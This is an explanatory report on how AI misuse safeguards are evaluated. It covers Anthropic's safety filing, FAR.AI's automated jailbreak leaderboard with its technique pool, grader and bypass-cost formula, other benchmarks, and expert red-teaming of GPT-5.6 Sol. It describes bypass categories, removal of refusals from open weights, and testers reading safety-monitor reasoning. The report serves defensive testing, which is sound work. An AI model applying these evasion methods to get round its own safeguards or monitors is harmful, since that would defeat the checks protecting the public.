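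The number of would-be attackers is probably the least certain input. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction from solid real-world statistics. There is slightly better evidence on how persistent attackers would be. In Anthropic's challenge, about 1.2% of the people who passed the first question answered all eight. But they were willing testers who faced no risk of prison, and the classifiers were not the ones Anthropic later deployed.

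The inputs are unlikely to be independent either. People patient enough to find a bypass are probably better than average at avoiding detection. If monitoring stops 90% of ordinary offenders but only half of these 20, then 10 get through instead of 2. Whether those who get through cause harm depends on the capability gain and on everything they must do away from the computer. An estimate like this is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure next than for declaring a product safe.

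### A real filing and a proposed common standard

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 report was the first worked example of this kind of filing for a real product. Anthropic prepared it in May 2025 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger protections as its models gain more dangerous capabilities. The policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. The company set no numerical risk threshold and counted only harm beyond what attackers could do with 2023 tools.

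The attacker in Anthropic's threat model has a basic scientific background and needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The main danger is therefore a publicly known universal bypass that does not degrade the model's answers. Anthropic judged other routes less likely: finding or buying a private bypass, abusing a vetted customer's access, stealing the model or using a stolen copy that someone else has released, and piecing together the information from innocent-looking questions. It acknowledged that its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little help, and it excluded short interactions from its main analysis.

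According to the filing, Anthropic tested its classifiers by applying known bypass techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the resulting prompts or replies. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The retraining took under an hour, although evaluation and deployment could add hours or days.

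Anthropic also ran a trial with 24 people who had scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and a third had a safeguarded model and a working bypass. The unguarded group did significantly better than the others, while the bypass group did no better than the search group. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate gain, and Anthropic warned against applying the result to all bypasses. Zhu and colleagues later found that stronger models kept most of their accuracy under a bypass, which is a further reason not to rely on the trial's result.

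Anthropic's central estimate was that a highly effective, publicly known universal bypass would be available on at most one day in five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether attackers need steady guidance. Someone who can save up questions and ask them all on one of those days would be hindered much less. The estimate is a judgement, and Anthropic published no calculation to support it.

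Outside readers could not check everything because Anthropic kept the details of its threat models internal. Most of the large-scale human testing was also done on earlier classifiers that were larger than the deployed ones. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside comparison of four developers, describes Anthropic's published evidence as decent but not a full valid safety case. Anthropic did state its assumptions openly enough for a critic to find the weak ones, and it committed to reassessing its argument at least once a year.

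By 2026 several developers were making similar claims, and outsiders had no agreed way to compare them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations to address this. Developers would report how well their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk, and how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. They would also report in a standard form how easily testers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they do.

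The third recommendation is to assess each major form of deployment separately, since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Under two others, developers would specify how their requirements tighten as the capability gain grows, and report how they reassess safeguards after new findings. The last two would give vetted researchers access to the most capable models, with additional oversight wherever the developer relaxes the model's own restrictions.

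Anthropic's filing already contains much of this material, including bypass effort, loss of capability and a procedure for vetted users. But Anthropic documents safeguards on partners' platforms only internally, and the filing treats the standard as pass or fail. GovAI offers a preliminary sketch of graded "safeguard levels", which could show that a deployment is adequate against a lone novice but not against a well-funded group. GovAI also notes that current evaluations concentrate on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. Access controls and monitoring had the largest effect on the result in the illustration above.

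Shared benchmarks also need care, because a higher block rate is not always better. Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of prompts or replies on a public test of hazardous biology knowledge and 100% in its own trial of attack planning. Anthropic did not aim for 100% on the public test because the test omits the most dangerous questions. A developer that blocked every item would score higher but would mostly be turning away students. An alternative is to set a minimum standard. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, bases its minimum on readily accessible bypasses.

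### When anyone can download the model

All these plans assume that the developer still controls the model, which is not true of open-weight models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that monitoring, withdrawal of access and screening of replies become unenforceable once the model's weights (its parameters) are public.

A developer can enforce some safeguards only when the model runs on the developer's servers. A classifier there checks every request before the model's answer reaches the user. With a downloaded model, the request never leaves the user's computer. The developer can supply a classifier with the download, but the user can choose not to run it. There is also no account to ban and no record of failed attempts to examine.

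A developer cannot recall a released model because it cannot delete copies on other people's machines. Publishing a safer version doesn't repair those copies, and an attacker can keep using the old one. Refusal training stays in the weights when they are copied, but Nikolić and colleagues found that users can remove it by retraining the model, with almost no loss of accuracy.

In the example safety case's terms, the evasion time *E(r)* falls close to zero once one person has removed the refusals and shared the result. In the invented example of 1,000 attackers, monitoring stops nobody, and the share who obtain a bypass may rise well above 2% because most can download one. Stealing a closed model's weights has much the same effect for whoever holds the copy, which is why Anthropic's filing lists it as a threat.

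A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, either by removing it from the training data or by training the finished model to forget it. Clymer and colleagues regard the first approach as unproven, partly because dangerous knowledge often has legitimate uses, and note that researchers have circumvented current methods of making models forget. The remaining arguments for release are that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that society can withstand its misuse, for example because defenders have hardened critical infrastructure. To show that the model lacks the ability, the developer must test copies with the refusals removed and with further training in the dangerous subject, because attackers can make those changes. It must finish these tests before publishing the weights, because it cannot withdraw them afterward.

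## Testing safeguards with automated attacks

In May 2026, FAR.AI sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, harmful requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused all of them. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that each of three bypasses then obtained harmful help at least 98% of the time in every domain.

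The most successful of the three attacks took about 15 minutes. Someone had posted it on social media for use against an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on every request. The other two, which relied on a false claim of authority and on text planted at the start of the model's reply, took 45 and 150 minutes and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The bypassed model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Struppek and colleagues ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own servers, where the company could still add a filter.

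DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have received a perfect score on a test made up only of direct harmful requests. Testers therefore use programs that disguise each request in many known ways, and count how often the model helps. These automated tests are cheap enough to repeat for each new model, and companies' results can be compared because every model faces the same attacks. Their main weakness is that they mostly cover attacks somebody has already thought of.

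### Goals, techniques, grader and pass mark

An automated test needs a set of harmful goals, a pool of techniques for disguising them, a grader that decides whether each response gives real help, and a pass mark. It also needs a set of harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would score best. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, documents the first four components in unusual detail but has no harmless requests.

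Its 360 goals are divided equally among five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals are requests for specific technical content that is harmful whatever the motive. A question about getting a gun for an attack would not qualify for this half, because anyone could ask the same question without mentioning the attack. The other half are less technical requests that state the harmful intent openly.

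FAR.AI used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its safeguards bypassed, to write most of the candidate goals. Two outside specialists then rated each technical goal for feasibility, harm, and whether an attacker could make it sound innocent. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures have industrial and educational uses. To check that the models could identify the goals as harmful, FAR.AI asked each of four models to label all 360. The models labelled the goal harmful, or blocked the question, in 1,439 of 1,440 cases. So when a bypass succeeds in this test, the model has very rarely misclassified the underlying request.

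The pool contains 67 techniques, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are ways of framing the request, such as embedding it in a document for the model to complete. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a false claim of authority. Seventeen change the request's form, for instance by encoding it, and six are fixed follow-up messages. FAR.AI usually adapted a published idea rather than copying the prompt, since developers tend to block the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

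OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini gives every response three scores from 0 to 1. The first measures how fully the response complies with the harmful request, and the second measures how relevant it is to the attacker's goal. For the third, the grader compares the response with a list of harmful details that a useful answer might contain. A response counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 on compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the list. The threshold for the list is lower because a response can be dangerous without containing every detail.

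FAR.AI calls a combination a universal bypass if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in one domain. The threshold is higher than a single success because an attacker planning a long project needs a technique that keeps working. However, it excludes combinations that succeed on half the goals, which would be quite useful to a patient attacker.

### A search in three stages

FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations. A program drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500 using techniques that tend to work in practice. Both sets were spread evenly over the 23 ways of framing a request.

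Running every combination on every goal would have required 2.16 million graded responses for four models. To reduce that number, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight goals per domain and kept only those that succeeded on at least four. It then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new goals and kept those that succeeded on at least 12. Finally, it ran the rest on all 72 goals in the domain and required at least 54 successes. The first stage took 240,000 responses, about a ninth of the full number.

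A cheap first stage could discard good bypasses by bad luck, but the binomial distribution shows that this should be rare. If a combination's true success rate is 75% and the trials are independent, its chance of at least four successes in eight is

1 − (1 + 24 + 252 + 1,512) ÷ 65,536 ≈ 97%

The terms in brackets give the probabilities of zero, one, two and three successes. The same combination passes the second stage 99.8% of the time. Passing the last stage is much less certain, because a combination whose true success rate is exactly at the pass mark reaches 54 of 72 only about 56% of the time. A combination with a true rate of 90% almost always passes all three stages. One with a true rate of 50% has a 64% chance of passing the first stage but almost no chance of passing the last.

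Real trials are not fully independent, because some goals are harder than others and a technique may work on one kind of question and fail on another. The calculation is still good enough to show that the early stages lose few strong bypasses, and that the final count is uncertain mainly for combinations close to 75%.

### What FAR.AI found

The four main models were their developers' flagships in mid-July 2026. Grok 4.5 comes from SpaceXAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind.

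| Model | Universal bypasses in 1,000 random combinations | Universal bypasses in 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |

When an expert chose the combinations instead of a random search, the share that worked rose from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. Across the ten pairs of model and domain (two models, five domains), the success rates of the random and expert-chosen combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search is therefore a reasonable way to find where a weakly defended model is weak, but it greatly understates how easily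 a skilled person could break it.

Neither of the weaker models had a universal bypass in biology, possibly because both companies placed a filter in front of the model for that subject and did much less for other subjects. When FAR.AI sent the goals undisguised, Google's system blocked 97% to 100% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, but none of the cyber, explosives or nuclear ones. SpaceXAI's system blocked more than 80% of the biology requests, 39% of the chemical ones and few or none of the others. Anthropic's system blocked all the requests.

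OpenAI's results don't fully fit this explanation. Its system blocked fewer than 3% of the undisguised chemical requests before generation, yet FAR.AI found no universal chemical bypass for GPT-5.6 Sol. Something else, such as refusal training or a check on the finished reply, must have stopped the chemical attacks. The share of requests blocked before generation is therefore a poor guide to how well the whole system withstands attack.

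FAR.AI also sent each goal ten times without disguising it, as a naive user might. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of the 180 technical goals, so those required no bypass. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on one goal, and Fable 5 on none.

Newer models were not always safer than the ones they replaced. Among the expert-chosen combinations, ten were universal biology bypasses for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal bypasses as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which FAR.AI had tested two weeks earlier, had no universal bypasses either, so the gap between companies predated the July models.

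### What a count of zero can show

The counts have a margin of error because they come from a random sample of 1,000 combinations out of more than 100 million. The Wilson method, which suits small proportions, gives 95% confidence intervals of about 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 in 1,000) and 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok 4.5 (63 in 1,000). The intervals do not overlap, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two models.

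A count of zero also has a margin of error. If a share *p* of combinations worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 independent draws would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Under a shortcut called the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a success. In a space of 100 million combinations, a rate of 0.3% would mean that roughly 300,000 work.

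The result is still strong evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were much harder to break by this method than the other two. It does not rule out a universal bypass among the combinations, and it provides no evidence about techniques outside the pool. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that experts at the AI Security Institute had broken every system they tested.

More random draws would lower the limit slowly. FAR.AI would need 10,000 draws without a success to bring it from 0.3% to 0.03%. Each of the expert's 500 combinations is probably more informative than a random draw, since the expert's combinations worked much more often on the weaker models. But they were not drawn at random, so FAR.AI cannot calculate a margin of error from them in the same way.

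### How FAR.AI puts a price on a bypass

The $58 and $278 are the money spent on each model divided by the number of universal bypasses found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok 4.5 and about $5,000 on the one against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An average of this kind is an awkward measure of what an attacker would pay. An attacker needs only one bypass, would stop after finding it, and would want to be sure that it was reliable. FAR.AI therefore also estimated the cost to a careful attacker who tests combinations one at a time. This attacker tries each combination on eight goals, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103. In simplified notation, the formula is

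cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* ÷ *W*) × *D*

*c* is the average price of one attempt, based on the developer's charges for the text sent and received, and *s* is the average chance that a combination passes the eight-goal screen. The expression in square brackets is the average number of attempts per combination. The eight screening attempts count towards the 103, so combinations that pass need only 95 more.

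*N* is the number of combinations in the pool. *W* is roughly how many combinations the attacker could expect to pass both tests, so the attacker must try *N* ÷ *W* combinations on average. To calculate *W*, FAR.AI multiplies each combination's chance of passing the screen by its chance of passing the longer test and adds the results. It discounts weak combinations before the longer test, treating a success rate of 50% or less as zero and a rate of 90% or more as 100%.

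The number of attempts, 103, comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With 103 attempts, the test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rating a combination above 75% when its true rate is 75%, and an 80% chance of correctly rating it above 75% when its true rate is 85%. A stricter test would need more attempts and cost more.

*D* corrects for near-duplicates. FAR.AI measures the similarity of two combinations by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number of different techniques they use between them, leaving out any technique that every combination contains. Two combinations of four techniques each that have two in common have a similarity of 2/6, or one-third. *D* is 1 if the successful combinations are all different, and it rises as more of them are variations on one idea.

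Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt costs 4 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the screen, 20 in 1,000 are expected to pass both tests, and the correction *D* is 2. Each combination then needs 17.5 attempts on average, which cost 70 cents. The attacker tries an average of 50 combinations to find one that passes both tests, which costs $35, and multiplying by *D* raises this to $70.

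The correction is debatable, because an attacker who draws at random from this pool will find ten similar successes as quickly as ten different ones. It makes more sense as a way to account for repairs, since a developer who blocks the idea behind ten similar attacks would disable all ten.

The formula gives these estimates for the four models:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
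|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The estimated cost of breaking a model depends heavily on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, which is the simple average. The formula gives $206 for the same model and domain, or $954 if the attacker skips the eight-goal screen. The announcement also says that a $58 attack drew harmful information in every domain. This goes further than the technical report, in which a bypass had to be universal in only one domain and none was universal in biology.

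For a model with no universal bypass, *W* is zero and the formula would give an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead sets *W* to 3, following the rule of three, and reports the result as a lower bound with 95% confidence. The bound applies to the average cost of a search, so a lucky attacker would pay less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average but would have a 26% chance of succeeding within 100. FAR.AI also reports the same $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal bypass, although the companies charge different prices. The figure is best read as a common limit on what this test could detect, and it cannot show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol has stronger safeguards.

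These dollar figures cover only the charges for using the model. They leave out the attacker's time, the replacement of banned accounts, and the cost of building the toolkit, which FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has. An attack would therefore cost a beginner more than the figures suggest. However, an expert who chose combinations well would need far fewer attempts, which would lower the charges.

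When FAR.AI varied the settings of the formula, the models' ranking stayed the same but the estimated prices changed. The median price across Gemini 3.1 Pro's five domains ranged from $285 to $3,300, depending on how many goals the attacker used for screening. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing models under the same method, but a requirement that a bypass cost at least $1,000 would mean little unless it specified the method.

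### How far to trust the grader

Every count and price above depends on GPT-5.4-mini's judgement of individual responses. To check these judgements, FAR.AI had five of its red-teamers label 600 responses. Two of them independently labelled the same fifth of the sample and mostly agreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

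After a review of the disagreements, human reviewers counted 246 responses as real bypasses and 354 as failures. The grader wrongly counted 8 of the failures as bypasses, a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of the real bypasses, or 23.6%. It missed a third of the bypasses in biology but only 11% in cyber. The false-positive rate was highest in chemistry, at 7.6%.

The review probably made the grader look somewhat better than it is. Reviewers rechecked only the 84 responses where the grader and the first human label disagreed, so the review could remove errors from the grader's count but not add any. Before the review, the miss rate was 28.5%. The reviewers did not know how each response had been labelled, which strengthens the check. However, none of the labellers specialised in the weapons domains, and they judged whether an answer was specific and actionable, not whether it was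 correct.

These rates apply to single responses, so they don't measure the share of universal bypasses that are false or missing. A universal bypass needs 54 successes out of 72. If the grader made independent mistakes 2.3% of the time, a useless combination would have almost no chance of being credited with 54 successes. False positives could produce a false universal bypass only if one technique repeatedly caused the grader to make the same mistake, for example by producing responses that look detailed but contain nothing useful.

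Missed bypasses can change the count much more. If the grader overlooked 23.6% of real successes for every combination, a combination would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75% on average. In biology, where the grader missed a third, even a perfect combination would average only 67% and would usually fail. This is an extreme case, because FAR.AI deliberately balanced most of its sample between responses the grader had accepted and rejected, which probably overstates the misses for a combination whose responses the grader mostly accepts. Still, the grader's misses may partly explain why no universal biology bypasses were found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They cannot fully explain it, because ten combinations met the same standard in biology on Grok 4.3.

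The sample included 200 responses from the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but after the review none of them counted as a real bypass, so FAR.AI has no measured miss rate for any Claude or GPT model. The grader might be just as accurate on these models, and finding no real bypasses in the sample suggests that there was little to miss. Still, a tester who wanted to rely on a result of zero bypasses should also have people read a sample of the responses that came closest to passing.

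Based on its own work on bypass testing, MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, recommends checking the grader separately for each family of attacks, because a grader can be accurate on average and still consistently misjudge one family. An encoded reply, for instance, may be harder to grade than a plain one. FAR.AI published its error rates by domain and by model, but not by technique.

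### The Minimal Standard and its fixed attacks

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if its developer has deployed reasonable, up-to-date safeguards such that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of the listed techniques reliably produces harmful help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard in July.

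The standard sets a minimum, so failing it is more informative than passing it. A model that fails can be broken by cheap, mostly public methods that other companies already defend against, so its developer cannot plausibly argue that nobody knows how to do better. Passing shows only that a model has withstood one set of attacks, as FAR.AI acknowledges. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI products they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

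To reach the floor, FAR.AI recommends layered safeguards, including monitors on the model's written reasoning and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. It also advises developers to test against combinations of attack techniques, because a safeguard that stops each one alone may fail when an attacker uses several together.

The standard's largest omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises a request based on the model's response and tries again, often thousands of times. Every attack in the test is fixed in advance, and even the follow-up messages stay the same whatever the model replies. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because running a separate search for so many combinations and goals would cost too much, but it acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. The automated search that defeated Anthropic's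 classifiers in the study by Zhu and colleagues was adaptive. Fable 5's result of zero therefore comes from a test that excluded the kind of attack most likely to change it.

Even a simple conversation can change whether an attack succeeds. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several turns on 15 models. With several turns, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro. The rate fell for some models, by as much as 35 percentage points, so a tester cannot estimate one rate by adjusting the other.

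FAR.AI also tested the models only as chatbots, whereas someone using a model to break into a network would give it tools and have it carry out long tasks. A safeguard that detects a request for malware might miss the same project when an agent works through it in small steps.

### Measuring the requests that safeguards wrongly block

FAR.AI's test includes no harmless requests, so it cannot show whether a safeguard would block those too. For example, Fable 5's classifiers blocked every undisguised harmful goal, but Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including harmless ones. The perfect result in biology may partly reflect that decision.

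A set of harmless questions is useful only if it includes some close to the boundary with harmful ones, because nearly every model will answer a question about baking bread. *XSTest*, an older set of 450 prompts, pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. Stanford AIMS Lab now marks it as saturated on its page for the set, meaning the scores no longer distinguish the better models from one another.

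SecureBio's BioTIER works on the same principle but requires much more knowledge of the subject. Specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers: topics that developers should restrict, those that verified researchers should be able to ask about, and biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports one score for hazardous prompts refused and another for harmless prompts answered. One Anthropic model's score on the harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026, long after its launch documents were published. A test of harmful requests alone would not have shown this improvement for users.

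Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines harmful and harmless requests in a single Safety Index, which the benchmarking company launched on 1 December. The index draws on four public evaluations and a new one that applies common bypass techniques. Its score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, and left out matters of judgement such as bias.

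A single score is convenient for a buyer, but it can hide a trade-off the buyer would not accept. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing harmful requests counted for two-thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for one-third. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 86, the same as a model that refused 90% and answered 78%. A hospital research group and a school might prefer different models.

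The company runs open-weight models on its own machines without classifiers, and tests commercial models through their developers' services. This puts open-weight models at a disadvantage in the ranking, but the disadvantage is fair because an attacker can also run them without classifiers.

### Why different tests rank models differently

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark first sends each system 1,200 harmful prompts in twelve risk categories without any attack. It then applies publicly known bypass techniques and reports the drop in safety as the "Resilience Gap". *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* explains that the same grader judges both runs, so the gap cannot come from a change of grader. None of the 39 text systems MLCommons tested was safer under attack than in ordinary use, and none earned a security grade above "Good".

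A system with a smaller gap can still be less safe if it starts from a lower level. For example, a system that handles 95% of prompts safely in ordinary use and 80% under attack has a gap of 15 percentage points. Another that handles 70% and 65% safely has a gap of only 5 points but is worse in both conditions. MLCommons withheld the names of the systems, so the results describe the state of the industry at the time but cannot help anyone choose a product.

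MLCommons has since worked to make such tests easier to reproduce and defend. Its newer method sorts single-message attacks by how they manipulate the model, placing each attack in exactly one category. Testers can then say which kinds of attack a benchmark covers and which it lacks. Even a large collection, such as FAR.AI's 67 techniques, may cover few kinds of attack if many of the techniques exploit the same weakness.

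The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides a more current comparison for models released after July. It tests how well safeguards stop models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, using single-message and multi-turn attacks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological misuse, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

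These percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts because Gray Swan averages over attempts, while FAR.AI looks for individual combinations that work nearly every time. A model with a low average could still have a universal bypass, and a model with a higher average might have only scattered successes that no attacker could repeat at will. At 2.9% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after 24 independent attempts, compared with 11 at 6.2%, so account monitoring has roughly twice as many chances to intervene at the lower rate. Keeping test items private makes it harder for outsiders to check the test.

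| Test | Attacks | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 1,500 fixed combinations of 67 techniques | Number of universal bypasses and the cost of finding one |
| MLCommons | Publicly known techniques | Fall in safety between ordinary use and attack |
| Artificial Analysis | Direct requests and common bypass techniques | Balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |
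| Gray Swan | Attacks in one message and over several turns, with private test items | Chance that one attempt succeeds |

A tester also has to record which safeguards were switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the same model. With all the production safeguards active, the model refused every request in a test about evading the screening meant to keep dangerous biological material from the wrong buyers. With the biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. The classifiers had hidden this weakness, and anyone who got past them would have met little further resistance. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A test of the finished product alone would have given a perfect score both before and after that update.

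## Testing safeguards with human experts

In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of techniques against GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal bypass. Experts at the AI Security Institute had already found universal bypasses that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. They found them in every round of their tests, often within hours. OpenAI included the institute's results in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report at launch.

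### Two kinds of search on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had also used automated searches to look for universal bypasses, spending more than 700,000 hours of processor time. Its methods included reinforcement learning, in which an attacking program is rewarded when it succeeds and learns from those rewards. OpenAI then tested the best bypass on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that the model works through over hundreds of steps with software tools. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the bypass and 83.6% without it, so the bypass barely reduced its ability. With blocking switched on, the bypassed model solved 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the rate fell to 0%.

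That zero is the result for one attack, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the repairs. The Institute's experts reported bypasses, OpenAI improved the system, and the experts found more in the next round. Some bypasses worked on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they seemed to preserve its performance on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the bypasses reported to it. The Institute expected further testing to find similar bypasses.

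FAR.AI tested the released product after those repairs, using fixed attacks on the model as a chatbot. Its result and the Institute's can both be right, since the Institute's experts worked on earlier versions, saw much more of the system and could change their approach as they went. But a buyer who saw only the leaderboard might have assumed that skilled people would need weeks to break the model.

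A skilled tester can guess why a safeguard blocked one request and design the next request to test that guess. Testers also find faults that no list of prompts was written to trigger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four successive classifier designs at Anthropic and reports that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure sometimes worked as bypasses. Even a perfect classifier can't block text that a product error keeps from reaching it. The paper also warns that a developer who relies only on synthetic tests can end up with safeguards fitted to those tests.

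The division between human and automated testing is becoming less clear. The AI Security Institute showed in February 2026 that the search for ways to bypass filters can be automated, and the private firms that tested GPT-5.6 Sol combined expert work with automated methods.

### Choices in setting up an exercise

OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations, which had access to GPT-5.6 Sol from 3 June 2026 and tested it for more than a month. The company prefers firms that have worked on several of its launches, because they already know its policies and safeguards and build up attack techniques over time. But regular partners may keep trying the same kinds of attack. Outsiders recruited through a paid public bounty bring less predictable ideas, but their skill and commitment vary much more.

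OpenAI repaired the safeguards while these firms were still testing. This is a good way to improve a product, but it leaves testers the least time with the last version, which complicates the final result. The problem had already arisen with the previous model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute took six hours to find a universal bypass that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying how well the final version worked. Testing meant to support a release decision therefore needs a last round on the exact configuration customers will get.

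Testers' access to the filters' decisions can affect the result as much as their skill does. Suppose a request must get past three filters, and a tester has ten ideas for each, of which one works. A tester who can see which filter blocked the request can get past them one at a time, in 30 attempts or fewer. A tester who sees only that the request was blocked may have to try all 1,000 combinations. Real filters overlap, so the difference is rarely this clear, but seeing which filter blocked a request still helps.

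Security testers use the term "grey-box access" for partial inside knowledge of a system. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the Institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and saw the classifiers' labels in real time. The private firms also saw the monitor's reasoning and the labels. Real attackers have no such access, so six hours of an expert's work with it might be equivalent to a much longer search without it. Nobody has published a reliable way to convert between the two. Developers still have good reason to grant the access, since expert time is scarce and a determined attacker may have months.

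Testers may also need a version of the model without safeguards, to check whether an answer obtained through a bypass is as good as an unrestricted one. OpenAI gave the Institute such versions of its models in 2025, along with prototypes of its safeguards and internal policy guidance, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers.

Account bans are harder to reproduce. Testers who look for a bypass send many requests that a developer would normally treat as evidence of misuse. OpenAI, for example, may respond by reviewing, restricting or closing the account. If the developer exempts testers from these measures, the measured time leaves out the work of obtaining new accounts. If it bans them, the exercise may end before they have learned anything about the classifiers. Clymer and colleagues' solution is to record when each ban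 would have happened and add time for it, which avoids both problems.

Everyone also has to agree in advance on what counts as success. OpenAI first checks whether an attack produces forbidden output on several examples, then tries promising attacks on longer tests such as CyberGym. The company worries most about universal bypasses because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

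The public learned of the Institute's and the private firms' findings on GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's own summary. OpenAI says it mitigated all the firms' findings before launch, but doesn't name the firms or say how many bypasses they found. That makes the assurance hard to weigh, because fixing two bypasses in a month of testing would suggest a different level of security from fixing two hundred.

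### How long the Institute's experts need

The UK AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023 and published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. Davies presented the main figures in a talk that month, saying that the time needed to find a bypass had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same progress as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations in the time to find a universal bypass.

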